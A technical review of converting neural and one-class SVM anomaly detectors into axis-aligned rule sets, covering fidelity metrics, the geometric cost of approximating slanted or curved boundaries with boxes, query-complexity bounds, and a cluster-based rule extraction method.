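# Converting a neural anomaly detector into axis-aligned rules: fidelity, generalisation and limits

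## What is converted, into what, and how the result is judged

An anomaly detector is a model trained on records of ordinary behaviour, such as a company's network traffic or the readings of a healthy machine, to flag records that differ from them. It scores each new record and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors are neural networks, which encode the boundary between normal and anomalous only implicitly, in weights that people cannot interpret. Rule extraction methods express that boundary as short if-then rules whose conditions each test a single feature, such as whether the mean packet size lies between two values. Because the rules are simpler than the network, they usually don't reproduce all of its decisions, and much of the research concerns the size of this discrepancy.

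### The detector: a score and a threshold

The most common example is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. If every layer were wide, the network could simply copy the input, so designers put a narrow layer in the middle that forces it to compress the input and then rebuild it. It learns to do this well only for data like its training data.

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical method. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the square root of the mean squared difference between the network's input and output. Suppose a traffic record has three features with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the network returns 0.25, 0.45 and 0.85, the error is 0.05. If it returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the error is 0.3. The threshold is the largest error from the training phase multiplied by a sensitivity factor of at least 1. Others set a lower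 threshold. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), for example, sets it at the 95th percentile of the errors on normal training data, so about one normal record in twenty will trigger an alert.

Low reconstruction error is sometimes a poor proxy for normality. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points arbitrarily far from its training data with no error, and they found similar behaviour in nonlinear ones. In their simplest example, every normal point has two equal features, so the network needs only one number to reconstruct it. If the training data stop at (10, 10), the network may still reconstruct (1000, 1000) perfectly. For an autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, they found an artificial image that resembled none of these digits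 but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Rules that exactly reproduce such a detector's decisions would also classify these anomalies as normal.

Attack data are scarce and new attacks keep appearing, so engineers usually train detectors on normal records alone. (Bouman and Heskes call this setting semi-supervised, while much of the security literature calls it unsupervised.) This makes it harder to extract rules from the detector. Suppose normal packets are between 400 and 600 bytes, and the detector flags everything above 900. The rules "at most 600", "at most 900" and "at most 5,000" all agree with the detector on every training record. Only inputs from outside the normal range can distinguish these rules, and the training set has none. An ordinary decision-tree learner that used the detector's answers on the training set as labels would have only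 one class and therefore nothing to split.

The extractor therefore has to make up inputs and query the detector about them. Blind search is infeasible in high dimensions. With 80 features, a common number for traffic data, there are about 10²⁴ combinations even if each feature takes only two values. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, list the lack of a second class as the first obstacle in the field. They add that an older extractor avoids this obstacle by assuming that the detector flags enough of its own training data, which a good detector with few false alarms will not do.

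### Rules, boxes and leaves

An axis-aligned rule is a conjunction of conditions, each comparing one feature with a constant. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, give this example for encrypted web traffic:

IF 430 ≤ pkt_len_mean ≤ 610 AND 9 ≤ fwd_pkts ≤ 22 THEN benign

The two features are the mean packet length in bytes and the number of forward packets. The rule surrounds one observed flow (a single exchange between two machines) with a mean packet length of 512 bytes and 14 forward packets. On a chart with these features as axes, the rule is a rectangle. With more features, it is a box with one dimension per feature, which many papers call a hyper-rectangle or hypercube. A feature that the rule omits can take any value, so the box is unbounded along that feature's axis.

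One box is seldom enough, because a server may handle web pages, email and database requests, and each kind of traffic occupies its own region. Extractors therefore produce a set of boxes C₁, …, Cₖ. The rule set treats an input as normal if it lies inside at least one box, and flags it as anomalous if it lies outside their union C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ. A rule set or tree built to imitate a detector is called a surrogate.

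The conditions that an input fails then explain the alert. For a denial-of-service attack, Li and colleagues list three conditions of normality that the flow violated. Its mean packet size was 57.33, where the rule required more than 101.68. The mean gap between packets was 0.00063, against a minimum of 0.063, and the connection lasted 0.00126, against a minimum of 12.61. A flood would be expected to produce tiny packets in rapid succession on very short connections, but this interpretation is Li and colleagues' own, and they did not test it on outside experts.

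Decision trees also produce boxes. At each branching, a tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left if the value is at or below the threshold, and right otherwise. The comparisons on the path from the root to an end node, called a leaf, together form an axis-aligned rule. A tree of depth D has at most 2ᴰ leaves, and they never overlap (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*).

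The leaves of a tree are always disjoint boxes, but not every set of disjoint boxes can be the leaves of a tree. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict hierarchy in which overlapping boxes are the most general class, followed by disjoint boxes and then tree leaves. For example, two overlapping boxes can cover a plus sign, while disjoint boxes need three. Similarly, four disjoint 2-by-1 boxes can form a pinwheel around the edge of a 3-by-3 square, leaving a 1-by-1 hole in the centre. A tree must begin with a cut straight across the whole square, and every such cut goes through at least one of the four boxes. To keep the boxes and the hole apart, the tree therefore has to split a box between two leaves.

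The difference matters to an operator because exactly one leaf applies to each input, whereas several overlapping boxes may contain the same input, so deleting one of them may change nothing. All three kinds fit a slanted boundary badly, because every face of a box is parallel to an axis.

### Querying the detector or reading its weights

Some extractors look inside the network, while others only send it inputs, record the outputs and fit a transparent model to the pairs. The second approach is called "pedagogical". According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Craven and Shavlik introduced it in 1994 and Andrews and colleagues named it a year later.

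"Decompositional" methods use the network's weights to find conditions sufficient to activate each hidden and output unit, then combine these into rules about the inputs. They rely on assumptions about the network. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) mentions that the units' activation values must be discrete after training, and *NN2Rules* (2022) found that existing methods assumed a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, which excludes most modern autoencoders. "Eclectic" methods both read the weights and query the network. A query-only extractor doesn't depend on the detector's internals, so Li and colleagues could run theirs unchanged on two kinds of autoencoder and on two detectors that are not neural networks.

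Black and colleagues showed that a learner needs on the order of kd·log(n/kd) queries to recover k boxes among n points in d dimensions. If the boxes are the leaves of a small tree, d + log n queries are enough. Both results assume that each answer identifies the box that contains the point. A detector's label is only "normal" or "anomalous", so many boxes share one label, and Black and colleagues point out that it is then easy to construct trees that require a number of queries proportional to n. The detector's score carries more information than its label, which is one reason extractors such as the one by Li and colleagues use the score to decide where to split.

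In *Ano2Rule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for converting a detector into rules because security operators have to audit the logic of the whole system as well as investigate single alerts, and because they can load rules directly into tools such as iptables and Snort, which already filter or inspect traffic by rules. *Genos* (2024), a system for programmable network switches, uses only axis-aligned rules because a switch can check them by simple comparison, without further arithmetic. Fu and colleagues stress that operators can also tighten, relax or disable a single rule without retraining anything.

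Auditing can expose a detector that is right for a bad reason. Li and colleagues (2023) describe a denial-of-service alert whose explanation relies on the sender's IP address. An expert would distrust it because the attack in a laboratory dataset may have come from one dedicated machine, in which case the address alone identifies the attack. The detector would score well in the laboratory but might fail elsewhere.

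### Measuring the copy

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the detector give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real anomalies that the surrogate flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of normal inputs that it does not flag. An invented test set of six normal and four anomalous inputs shows how far these measures can diverge.

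| Input | Truth | Detector | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 2 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 3 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 4 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 5 | normal | normal | anomalous | normal |
| 6 | normal | anomalous | anomalous | normal |
| 7 | anomalous | anomalous | anomalous | anomalous |
| 8 | anomalous | anomalous | anomalous | anomalous |
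| 9 | anomalous | normal | normal | anomalous |
| 10 | anomalous | normal | normal | anomalous |

The detector is right on seven of the ten inputs. Surrogate A agrees with it on nine, a fidelity of 0.9, but is right on only six, with a TPR of 2/4 and a TNR of 4/6. Surrogate B is right on all ten and has a fidelity of 0.7. A is therefore the better explanation of this detector, but B is the better filter. Because there are only two possible answers, each disagreement either corrects one of the detector's errors or adds a new one, so the surrogate's accuracy differs from the detector's by at most 1 minus the fidelity.

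Experiments also show that fidelity and accuracy can diverge. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched a neural network's output but sometimes predicted worse than a plain linear model fitted directly to the data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) concludes that fidelity and accuracy need to be assessed separately. A box rule can even be more accurate than the network on inputs where the two disagree. In Bouman and Heskes's diagonal example, a finite box around the training data excludes (1000, 1000), so the rule flags an anomaly that the autoencoder misses.

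Burger also defines fidelity as agreement under a specified distribution of inputs, so a score means little unless the test set is known. Changing the proportion of normal to anomalous inputs alone can change the score.

Coverage is the share of inputs, usually normal ones, that fall inside at least one rule. If the rules describe only normality and everything else counts as anomalous, coverage of normal inputs equals the TNR, because the surrogate classifies an input as normal exactly when it falls inside a rule. Coverage is easy to raise, since a single rule spanning the entire feature space has a coverage of 1 and detects nothing. Something close to this happened in the comparison by Li and colleagues. On CIC-IDS2017, a public set of labelled network traffic, an older extractor applied to one of the detectors reached a TNR of 1.00 with a TPR of 0.00.

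Robustness measures whether a surrogate keeps its answer when small changes to an input leave the detector's answer unchanged. A high robustness score alone is also easy to get, because a surrogate that flags everything never changes its answer. In the same comparison, a surrogate built from LIME, a popular method that fits simple linear models around individual inputs, scored 0.9999 for robustness on the autoencoder but had a TNR of 0.0014.

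Rule count is the simplest measure and the one closest to readability. Higher fidelity often requires more rules. Fu and colleagues report 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017. Hardly anyone will read the whole set, but an operator can read the one rule relevant to an alert, and a filtering program can load them all.

### Same answers, different reasons

The measures so far compare only the two models' answers. Bonasera and Carrizosa call agreement in answers external fidelity, and agreement in how the models reach them internal fidelity. For example, if mean packet size and total bytes rise and fall together in ordinary traffic, the detector might react to packet size while the rule tests total bytes. The answers would match until some traffic broke the correlation, but even before then the feature shown in every alert would be wrong.

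Internal fidelity is hard to measure. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics from 362 publications, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that explanations have no ground truth to check against, because establishing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning. A common substitute is to rank the features by importance for each model and correlate the rankings.

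Models can agree much more closely on their predictions than on the reasons for them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared language models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, by removing words from the text. The agreement score was 0.719 for the models' predictions and 0.168 for the importance of the words behind them. Language models are very different from traffic filters, so these figures do not carry over, but they make it unsafe to assume that models that give the same answers do so for the same reasons.

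Few studies have checked whether a rule surrogate for tabular data decides on the same basis as its black box. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, knew of no earlier one. To make the two more consistent, they give the rule learner the black box's feature ranking, so that it builds its conditions from the features that matter most to the model.

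## A slanted band and a ball: how many boxes a boundary costs

Box rules can follow a slanted boundary only in steps, and for a small detector simple geometry gives the number of steps.

### A band across a square

Suppose two features, x1 and x2, rise and fall together, such as the packets sent and the packets acknowledged on a connection, and each is scaled to run from 0 to 1. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit compresses the pair into a single number. If the two features have the same mean and spread, the best number to keep is their average, and the network returns that average for both, so (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.55, 0.55). Each feature is off by half the difference between them, which makes the reconstruction error |x1 − x2|/2. With a threshold of 0.025, the detector accepts every input with |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.05 and flags the rest.

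On a chart, the accepted inputs form a band along the diagonal of the unit square. The flagged inputs fill two right-angled triangles with legs of length 1 − w, where w is the largest permitted difference, here 0.05. The triangles have a total area of (1 − w)² = 0.9025, and the band has the remaining 0.0975.

The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) both lie in the band, and the only box in the square that contains both is the square itself. A single rule that covers all the normal inputs therefore flags nothing.

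Using more boxes fits the band more closely. If we cut the square into k vertical strips of width 1/k, we can cover the band in each strip with the shortest box that contains it. The band is 2w tall at each value of x1 and rises by 1/k across the strip, so the box must be 1/k + 2w tall. Each box therefore covers 1/k × 1/k more area than the band, for a total excess of 1/k across the k strips. The true excess is slightly lower because the boxes near the two ends stop at the edge of the square.

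| Boxes | Area accepted | Wrongly accepted | Agreement with the detector over the whole square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.9025 | 9.75% |
| 10 | 0.1900 | 0.0925 | 90.75% |
| 100 | 0.1070 | 0.0095 | 99.05% |

A better arrangement of boxes would help little. A box that covers a stretch of the band's upper edge of width ℓ also contains the triangle above that stretch, which has an area of ℓ²/2. The upper edge is 1 − w wide, so the total area of these triangles is smallest when the k boxes divide the edge equally, and is then (1 − w)²/(2k). The triangles below the lower edge add at least the same area, so k boxes wrongly accept an area of at least (1 − w)²/k, which is 0.9025/k here.

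All three rule sets agree with the detector on every normal input, so each would have perfect fidelity on a test set of normal records. They differ only outside the band. The ten-box rules classify the input (0.31, 0.44) as normal because it falls in the box 0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4, 0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.45, although its features differ by 0.13, more than twice the permitted amount. The 100-box rules flag it as anomalous.

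### One edge, then more features

For a decision tree, a single slanted edge is the simplest case. Suppose a detector accepts an input when x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which is the lower left half of the unit square. A tree can cut the square into k equal vertical strips, then cut each strip once at the height where the edge crosses its middle. It misclassifies two triangles per strip, one on each side of the crossing, with legs of 1/(2k). Each has an area of 1/(8k²), so the total error is 2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k). An error of 1% therefore requires 25 strips, or 50 leaves at two per strip.

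No tree can do this with fewer leaves. The leaves divide the edge into stretches, and a leaf with a stretch ℓ wide contains the square that has this stretch as its diagonal. Half of that square, an area of ℓ²/2, is wrong whichever label the leaf has. With L leaves, the total error is therefore at least L × (1/L)²/2 = 1/(2L), which is 1% at L = 50. For 99.9% agreement, the tree needs 500 leaves.

In d dimensions, the number of leaves needed grows much faster as the allowed error shrinks. A tree can divide the first d − 1 features into intervals of length h, which makes (1/h)^(d−1) columns, and cut each column once along the last feature. Within a column, the height of the slanted boundary varies by an amount proportional to h, so the column's error is proportional to h^(d−1) × h = h^d. The total error over all the columns is then proportional to h. An error of ε therefore needs an h proportional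 to ε, and a number of leaves of order (1/ε)^(d−1). Other trees cannot improve on this order, because a leaf that covers a patch of boundary of size h^(d−1) has an error of at least a fixed multiple of h^d, as in the square.

Halving the error thus doubles the number of leaves in two dimensions, quadruples it in three and multiplies it by 512 in ten. This holds if the data are uniform, d stays fixed while ε shrinks, and every feature affects the boundary. If only m of the 80 features in a traffic record appear in the slanted condition, the exponent is m − 1.

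### The ball in its box

A linear autoencoder with d features and m hidden units keeps m directions and discards d − m. Its score grows with the input's distance from the centre in the discarded directions, so it accepts inputs that fall within a ball in those directions, whatever their values in the kept directions. In the simplest case, with one discarded direction, the ball is an interval and the accepted region is a band. With two, the ball is a disc and the region is a round tube. A detector with 80 features and a narrow middle layer discards dozens of directions.

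To isolate the effect of roundness, consider a detector that accepts every input within distance 1 of a centre. The smallest box around this ball is a cube with sides of length 2. The ball fills 78.5% of the cube in two dimensions, 52.4% in three and 0.25% in ten. The box agrees with the detector on all normal inputs in all three cases, but on only 0.25% of inputs drawn uniformly from the ten-dimensional cube.

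The box misses inputs that are mildly unusual on many features at once. It catches an input that lies 1.5 from the centre on one feature, because that input fails a condition. But an input that lies 0.5 from the centre on each of ten features passes every condition, even though its distance from the centre is √(10 × 0.25) ≈ 1.58 and the detector flags it. A box small enough to fit inside the ten-dimensional ball would avoid these misses, but it would hold at most 0.4% of the ball's volume. It would therefore flag nearly all normal inputs if they were spread evenly through the ball.

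### Where the slants come from

Most neural detectors are not linear, but many consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the boundary between off and on is where the weighted sum of the features crosses zero. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. It is perpendicular to a feature's axis only if every weight but one is zero, and ordinary training does not push the weights toward that.

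*DeepShare* (2025) lists the boundaries that a network can produce in the plane with one hidden layer containing a single ReLU unit and any number of linear units. The boundary, if there is one, is a straight line, two parallel lines, or two straight pieces that meet at a point. The band's boundary is two parallel lines, and such a network can produce it because |x1 − x2| = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2).

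Larger networks have more pieces. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) converts a whole ReLU network into a tree that reproduces it exactly. Each split tests whether one unit is active, and once every unit's state is known, the network is a linear function. But the splits test weighted sums of many features, and Monke and colleagues call such trees "possibly too complex to understand". They instead use the trees to calculate how much each feature matters.

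Size is a further obstacle, since M units have up to 2^M combinations of on and off. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) use this fact in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* to represent a tree with slanted splits and 2^M leaves using only M neurons.

An autoencoder's boundary is usually curved as well as slanted. Its reconstruction is linear within each region, but the error squares the differences between input and reconstruction, so the boundary there is usually part of an ellipsoid or a tube. It is flat only in special cases such as the band.

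Representing a box with a network is much easier than representing a network with boxes. A network can represent a box with 2d ReLU units, one for each limit. Each unit measures how much the input violates its limit, and the network accepts the input if the violations add up to zero. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, proved that thresholding a smooth score from a shallow ReLU network can recover a box exactly. Difficulties arise only if the score itself must resemble the tree's output. If it has to jump from 0 to 1 at the faces of the box, Kumar's measure of geometric complexity becomes infinite. A detector avoids this problem because it needs only the thresholded answer.

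### Trees with slanted or soft splits

A tree can also use slanted splits, which compare a weighted sum of features with a constant. It can then represent the band exactly with two splits and three leaves. According to *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025), researchers found early on that such splits give compact and accurate models when boundaries are tilted.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) warns that slanted splits can be harder to interpret, especially when many features have non-zero weights. *CART-ELC* (2025) is more favourable, describing trees with such splits as shallower and still fairly interpretable. Readability depends largely on the sum used in each split. "Packets sent minus packets acknowledged is at most 0.05" is as clear as any interval, but a sum of 80 features with fractional weights is harder to understand.

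*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes one compromise, which is to allow at most M features per split. A longer sum may also be readable if experts already know it. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), the weighted sum resembles a bridge health index, and the split acts like a trigger for maintenance. However, a network switch that can only compare values may not be able to compute even a readable sum.

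Slanted splits are also harder to find. For n records with m features, *CART-ELC* puts the number of distinct slanted cuts at up to 2^m times the number of ways to choose m records from n. With 1,000 records and ten features, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁶, compared with at most 10,000 cuts on single features. OC1 searches for slanted splits by hill-climbing at each node, while Rotation Forest rotates groups of features first and then makes ordinary splits. Rotation solves the band completely, because the band is a single interval once x1 − x2 is a feature.

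Soft splits replace the yes-or-no test with a gradual one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the function tanh(γu) to convert the distance u from the threshold into a value between −1 and 1. The larger γ is, the closer this is to a hard cut. An input near a threshold receives a blend of several leaves' outputs, so the boundary can curve or slant. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a reader can still trace the path from root to leaf, but when the output is a blend, that path explains only part of it.

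### Box surrogates for deeper networks

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested these trees inside LIME. To explain an input, LIME generates random variations of it, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the input. They compared three such models: linear regression, an ordinary tree with single-feature splits, and a soft tree that starts as a copy of the ordinary tree and adjusts all its splits together. Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

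The network in the main experiment had four hidden layers.

| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

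The soft tree beat the ordinary tree on all eight datasets. On Diabetes and Ames Housing, even the linear model beat the ordinary tree by more than 0.3. A high linear score means the network's output is close to a slanted plane around each input. A tree with single-feature splits can only approximate that plane with a staircase.

In a second experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos varied the number of hidden layers. The ordinary tree's fidelity levelled off or fell once the network had two or three. The linear model's fidelity often dropped below 0.2 at three or more, while the soft tree's held up better. They attribute the ordinary tree's decline to its rigid splits. This is plausible, but the soft tree also benefits from gradient descent, which tunes all its splits jointly, while an ordinary learner picks them one by one. A simple surrogate can sometimes still approximate a deep network, as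 the linear scores on Diabetes and Ames Housing show.

The networks were classifiers and regression models, so the results carry over to anomaly detectors only by analogy. The soft tree was also less consistent. Across repeated explanations of the same input on Digits, the average similarity between feature weights was 0.816 for the soft tree and 0.961 for the ordinary tree.

### Any accuracy, but no limit on depth

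The leaf counts for the slanted edge assumed uniform data. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, consider all distributions at once. They fix a target region and a family of simple tests, and ask how deep a tree of such tests must be to match the target on all but a share ε of the data. Their main theorem covers families of limited complexity (those with a finite VC dimension), which include single-feature thresholds when the number of features is fixed. For these, exactly one of the following holds:

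- Under some distribution, trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the target.
- Trees can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but no limit on their depth, even one that depends on ε, holds for all distributions.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

No intermediate case exists, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as ε shrinks. The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than random guessing. If they can, a majority vote of a fixed number of them will label any finite sample correctly, and stacking these trees under one another produces a single tree of fixed depth. If they cannot, for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth fail, and a suitable mixture of these distributions makes any proposed depth limit fail.

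A slanted half-plane belongs to the middle category when each split tests a single feature. Bressan and colleagues show that trees can approximate any region that can be built from the tests using countably many unions and complements. A half-plane can be built this way from small boxes, so trees can approximate it to any accuracy under any distribution.

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows that no fixed tree depth is enough to approximate every slanted boundary. Its example places groups of four points at (1, −1), (2, −2), (3, −3) and so on, along the line x1 + x2 = 0. In each group, two points lie just above the line and two just below. A cut on either feature splits only the groups right beside it. Each unsplit group reaches a leaf with half its points above the line and half below, so any label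 is right for only half of them. With n points and a tree of size s, accuracy is at most 1/2 + 4s/n. For 20,000 points, a tree with 50 leaves cannot exceed 51%.

Shrinking the pattern to fit along the edge in the unit square doesn't change the number of leaves needed, because the cuts can shrink with it. That number therefore depends on the data as much as on the boundary. With 50 leaves, a tree can match this edge to 99% on uniform data but do little better than guessing on data concentrated around the edge.

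### When a few boxes are enough

The task is easier when the data stay away from the boundary. In the strip construction for x1 + x2 = 1, the tree makes errors only where |x1 + x2 − 1| is at most 1/(2k). If |x1 + x2 − 1| is above 0.02 for every input, the 50-leaf tree makes no errors, however the inputs are otherwise distributed.

Moshkovitz and colleagues proved more general results. Suppose that each of d features runs from −1 to 1, and that any two inputs with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature. Then a tree of depth at most 6d/r fits the data without error, however many examples there are. The number of leaves can still be exponential in d, as in their worst case, parity, where every feature is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. The two labels stay evenly balanced until a path has tested all d features, so a tree that beats guessing by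 a fixed amount needs a number of leaves proportional to 2^d.

A stronger assumption removes the dependence on d. If a slanted plane separates the two labels with a margin γ on each side, at least one single-feature test does better than chance. A standard greedy learner can use such tests to build a tree of size 1/ε^O(1/γ²) with error ε.

This guarantee can be very weak, since a margin of 0.1 makes the exponent in the formula on the order of 100. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured the margins of 13 real datasets, after removing the points that prevented separation, and found values from 0.000002 to 0.33. Ordinary trees did far better than the formula suggests. On spambase, which had the smallest margin, they averaged 154 internal nodes and classified 92% of test examples correctly.

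Tight clusters also reduce the number of boxes needed. If normal traffic occupies only three short stretches of the band, three boxes cover it. The detector would also accept the empty stretches between them, which the boxes reject, but this disagreement affects fidelity only if test inputs fall there.

The detector's threshold partly determines whether there is a gap between the normal records and the boundary. A threshold at or above the largest training error, like *Kitsune*'s, can leave one. A threshold at the 95th percentile puts the boundary inside the normal data, so a rule set has to reproduce the boundary where records lie on both sides.

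Extra leaves also require more data. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (Xu, Ghosh and Tan, 2026) bounds the error of a fitted regression tree with L leaves by the sum of two terms. The first is the error of the best tree of that size, which falls as L grows. The second is proportional to L·log(nd)/n for n examples, so it rises with L. An extractor can reduce the second term by querying the detector more often.

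### What boxes cost in queries

Black and colleagues proved their query bound for k boxes with a simple procedure. The learner repeatedly queries a random point whose label it cannot yet deduce. Once several queried points have the same label, every point inside their bounding box must share it, so the learner can skip those. With d features, each bounding box has only 2d faces, and points that push a face outward soon become rare. For ten boxes, 80 features and a pool of a million points, this procedure needs at most about 23,000 queries on average.

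| Type of boxes | Queries needed for n points |
|---|---|
| General boxes, with no data in the overlaps | order kd·log(n/kd) |
| Disjoint boxes, at least 2^d of them | order kd·log(n/kd) |
| Disjoint boxes, a small fixed number | at most order d·log n / log d |
| Leaves of a tree of small fixed size | order d + log n |

Tree leaves need the fewest boxes because a single cut on one feature always separates some of the labels from the rest, and the learner can search all d features for it in parallel. But the constant in the upper bound grows exponentially with the number of leaves, so this advantage may disappear for large trees.

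All these bounds assume that each box has one label. A detector uses two labels, normal and anomalous, so the bounding-box shortcut fails. In the band, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) are both normal, but their bounding box also contains (0.1, 0.9), which is anomalous.

Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, show that the number of queries can grow in proportion to the pool size n even when a tree has only two cuts. Their example again uses points on a slanted line. Suppose the pool is the points (i, −i) for whole numbers i from −500 to 500, and the tree answers "yes" when x1 ≥ j and x2 ≥ −j, for some unknown j in this range. Only the point (j, −j) gets a "yes". Each "no" rules out only one value of j, so the learner may need 1,000 queries. If the tree's three leaves had different labels, each answer would reveal whether j was higher or lower,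 and ten queries would be enough.

According to the same paper, a learner that can query only a given pool of points may also need a number of queries proportional to n to learn a slanted half-plane. For example, if the points lie on a circle, a half-plane can separate any one of them from the rest. If the learner can invent inputs, the number of queries falls to about d·log n, up to factors of log d. Extractors do invent inputs, although some may not correspond to any possible traffic.

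Ten queries along the line x1 = 0.25 and ten along x1 = 0.75 locate the edge in the unit square to within about a thousandth, if each query halves the interval in which the edge can lie. A tree with single-feature splits still needs 500 leaves to express that edge with 99.9% agreement.

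## Boxes around clusters: rules from a one-class support vector machine

The strip constructions for the diagonal band need a formula for the boundary, but an extractor may have only the training records and the detector's outputs. Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019; journal version 2022) built boxes from these alone in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*. They knew of no earlier evaluation of rule extraction for unsupervised outlier detectors. One of their aims was to explain unusual call volumes at a call centre run by Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company where two of them worked.

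The detector is a one-class support vector machine, a kernel method rather than a neural network. The case is still relevant because the detector's boundary is usually curved, like an autoencoder's. The extractor also does not use the detector's internals, so it would run unchanged on an autoencoder.

### How the detector decides

A one-class support vector machine compares each new input with a selection of training records called support vectors. The comparison uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the similarity is exp(−γr²), where r is the distance between the records. At γ = 0.1, the value in the experiments, it is 0.90 at a distance of 1, 0.41 at a distance of 3 and almost zero at 10. The detector multiplies each similarity by a learned weight αᵢ, adds up the results, and accepts the input x if

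Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ,

where K is the kernel, the xᵢ are the support vectors and ρ is a learned threshold. The accepted region therefore consists of one or more rounded areas around the dense parts of the data. Before training, the user chooses a number ν, which is an upper limit on the share of training records that the detector may flag. Barbado and colleagues set it to 0.1. They also tried a linear kernel, which makes the boundary flat.

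### Cluster, draw a box, check, repeat

Barbado and colleagues keep a rule only if its box contains no training record with the opposite label. They argue that, at Telefónica, it is generally better to explain some unusual days with full confidence than to explain every day and sometimes be wrong. The method, which adapts an older one for support vector machines with two labelled classes, works as follows:

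1. Run the detector on the training data, and separate the records it accepts from those it flags.
2. Group the accepted records into clusters with K-Means++, an algorithm that assigns each record to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
3. Draw a box around each cluster, using the records farthest from its centre to fix the limits.
4. Check whether any flagged record lies inside the box. If none does, the box becomes a rule.
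5. If one does, form smaller clusters and repeat, up to a maximum number of rounds.
6. Delete every rule whose box lies entirely inside another.

The same procedure can draw boxes around the flagged records, with the two labels swapped.

As an invented example, take six hours at a call centre that the detector accepts and one that it flags.

| Hour | Calls | Operators on duty | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
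| A | 100 | 10 | normal |
| B | 200 | 30 | normal |
| C | 300 | 20 | normal |
| D | 700 | 80 | normal |
| E | 800 | 70 | normal |
| F | 900 | 90 | normal |
| G | 800 | 20 | anomalous |

With a single cluster, the box is 100 ≤ calls ≤ 900 AND 10 ≤ operators ≤ 90. Hour G lies inside it, so the box fails the check. With two clusters, K-Means++ separates the quiet hours A to C from the busy hours D to F, and the boxes become:

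IF 100 ≤ calls ≤ 300 AND 10 ≤ operators ≤ 30 THEN normal

IF 700 ≤ calls ≤ 900 AND 70 ≤ operators ≤ 90 THEN normal

Hour G is now outside both boxes, and the algorithm stops. The manager can also see from the second rule that hour G, with 800 calls, would have been normal with at least 70 operators. But the algorithm has checked the boxes only at the seven training records. An hour with 500 calls and 50 operators falls outside both boxes, yet the detector may well classify it as normal.

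### Variants and categorical features

If one of the two boxes had still contained a flagged record, the older method would have clustered all the accepted records again, with one more cluster than before. Barbado and colleagues call their implementation of this method "keep_reset", and they also test a modified version called "keep". Their other modification, "split", leaves the successful boxes unchanged and divides each failed cluster in two. In all three variants, records whose boxes still fail when the algorithm reaches its limit on rounds have no rule.

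Categorical features, such as whether a patient smokes, have no natural distances for K-Means++ to use. Barbado and colleagues therefore divide the data by every combination of categorical values and cluster the numerical features separately within each. Four yes-or-no features can produce up to 16 groups, each of which needs at least one rule. They also test an alternative, K-Prototypes, which clusters numerical and categorical features together but often left few usable rules. On the four datasets with categorical features, "keep" with K-Prototypes and the RBF kernel produced 22, 3, 0 and 3 rules for normal records.

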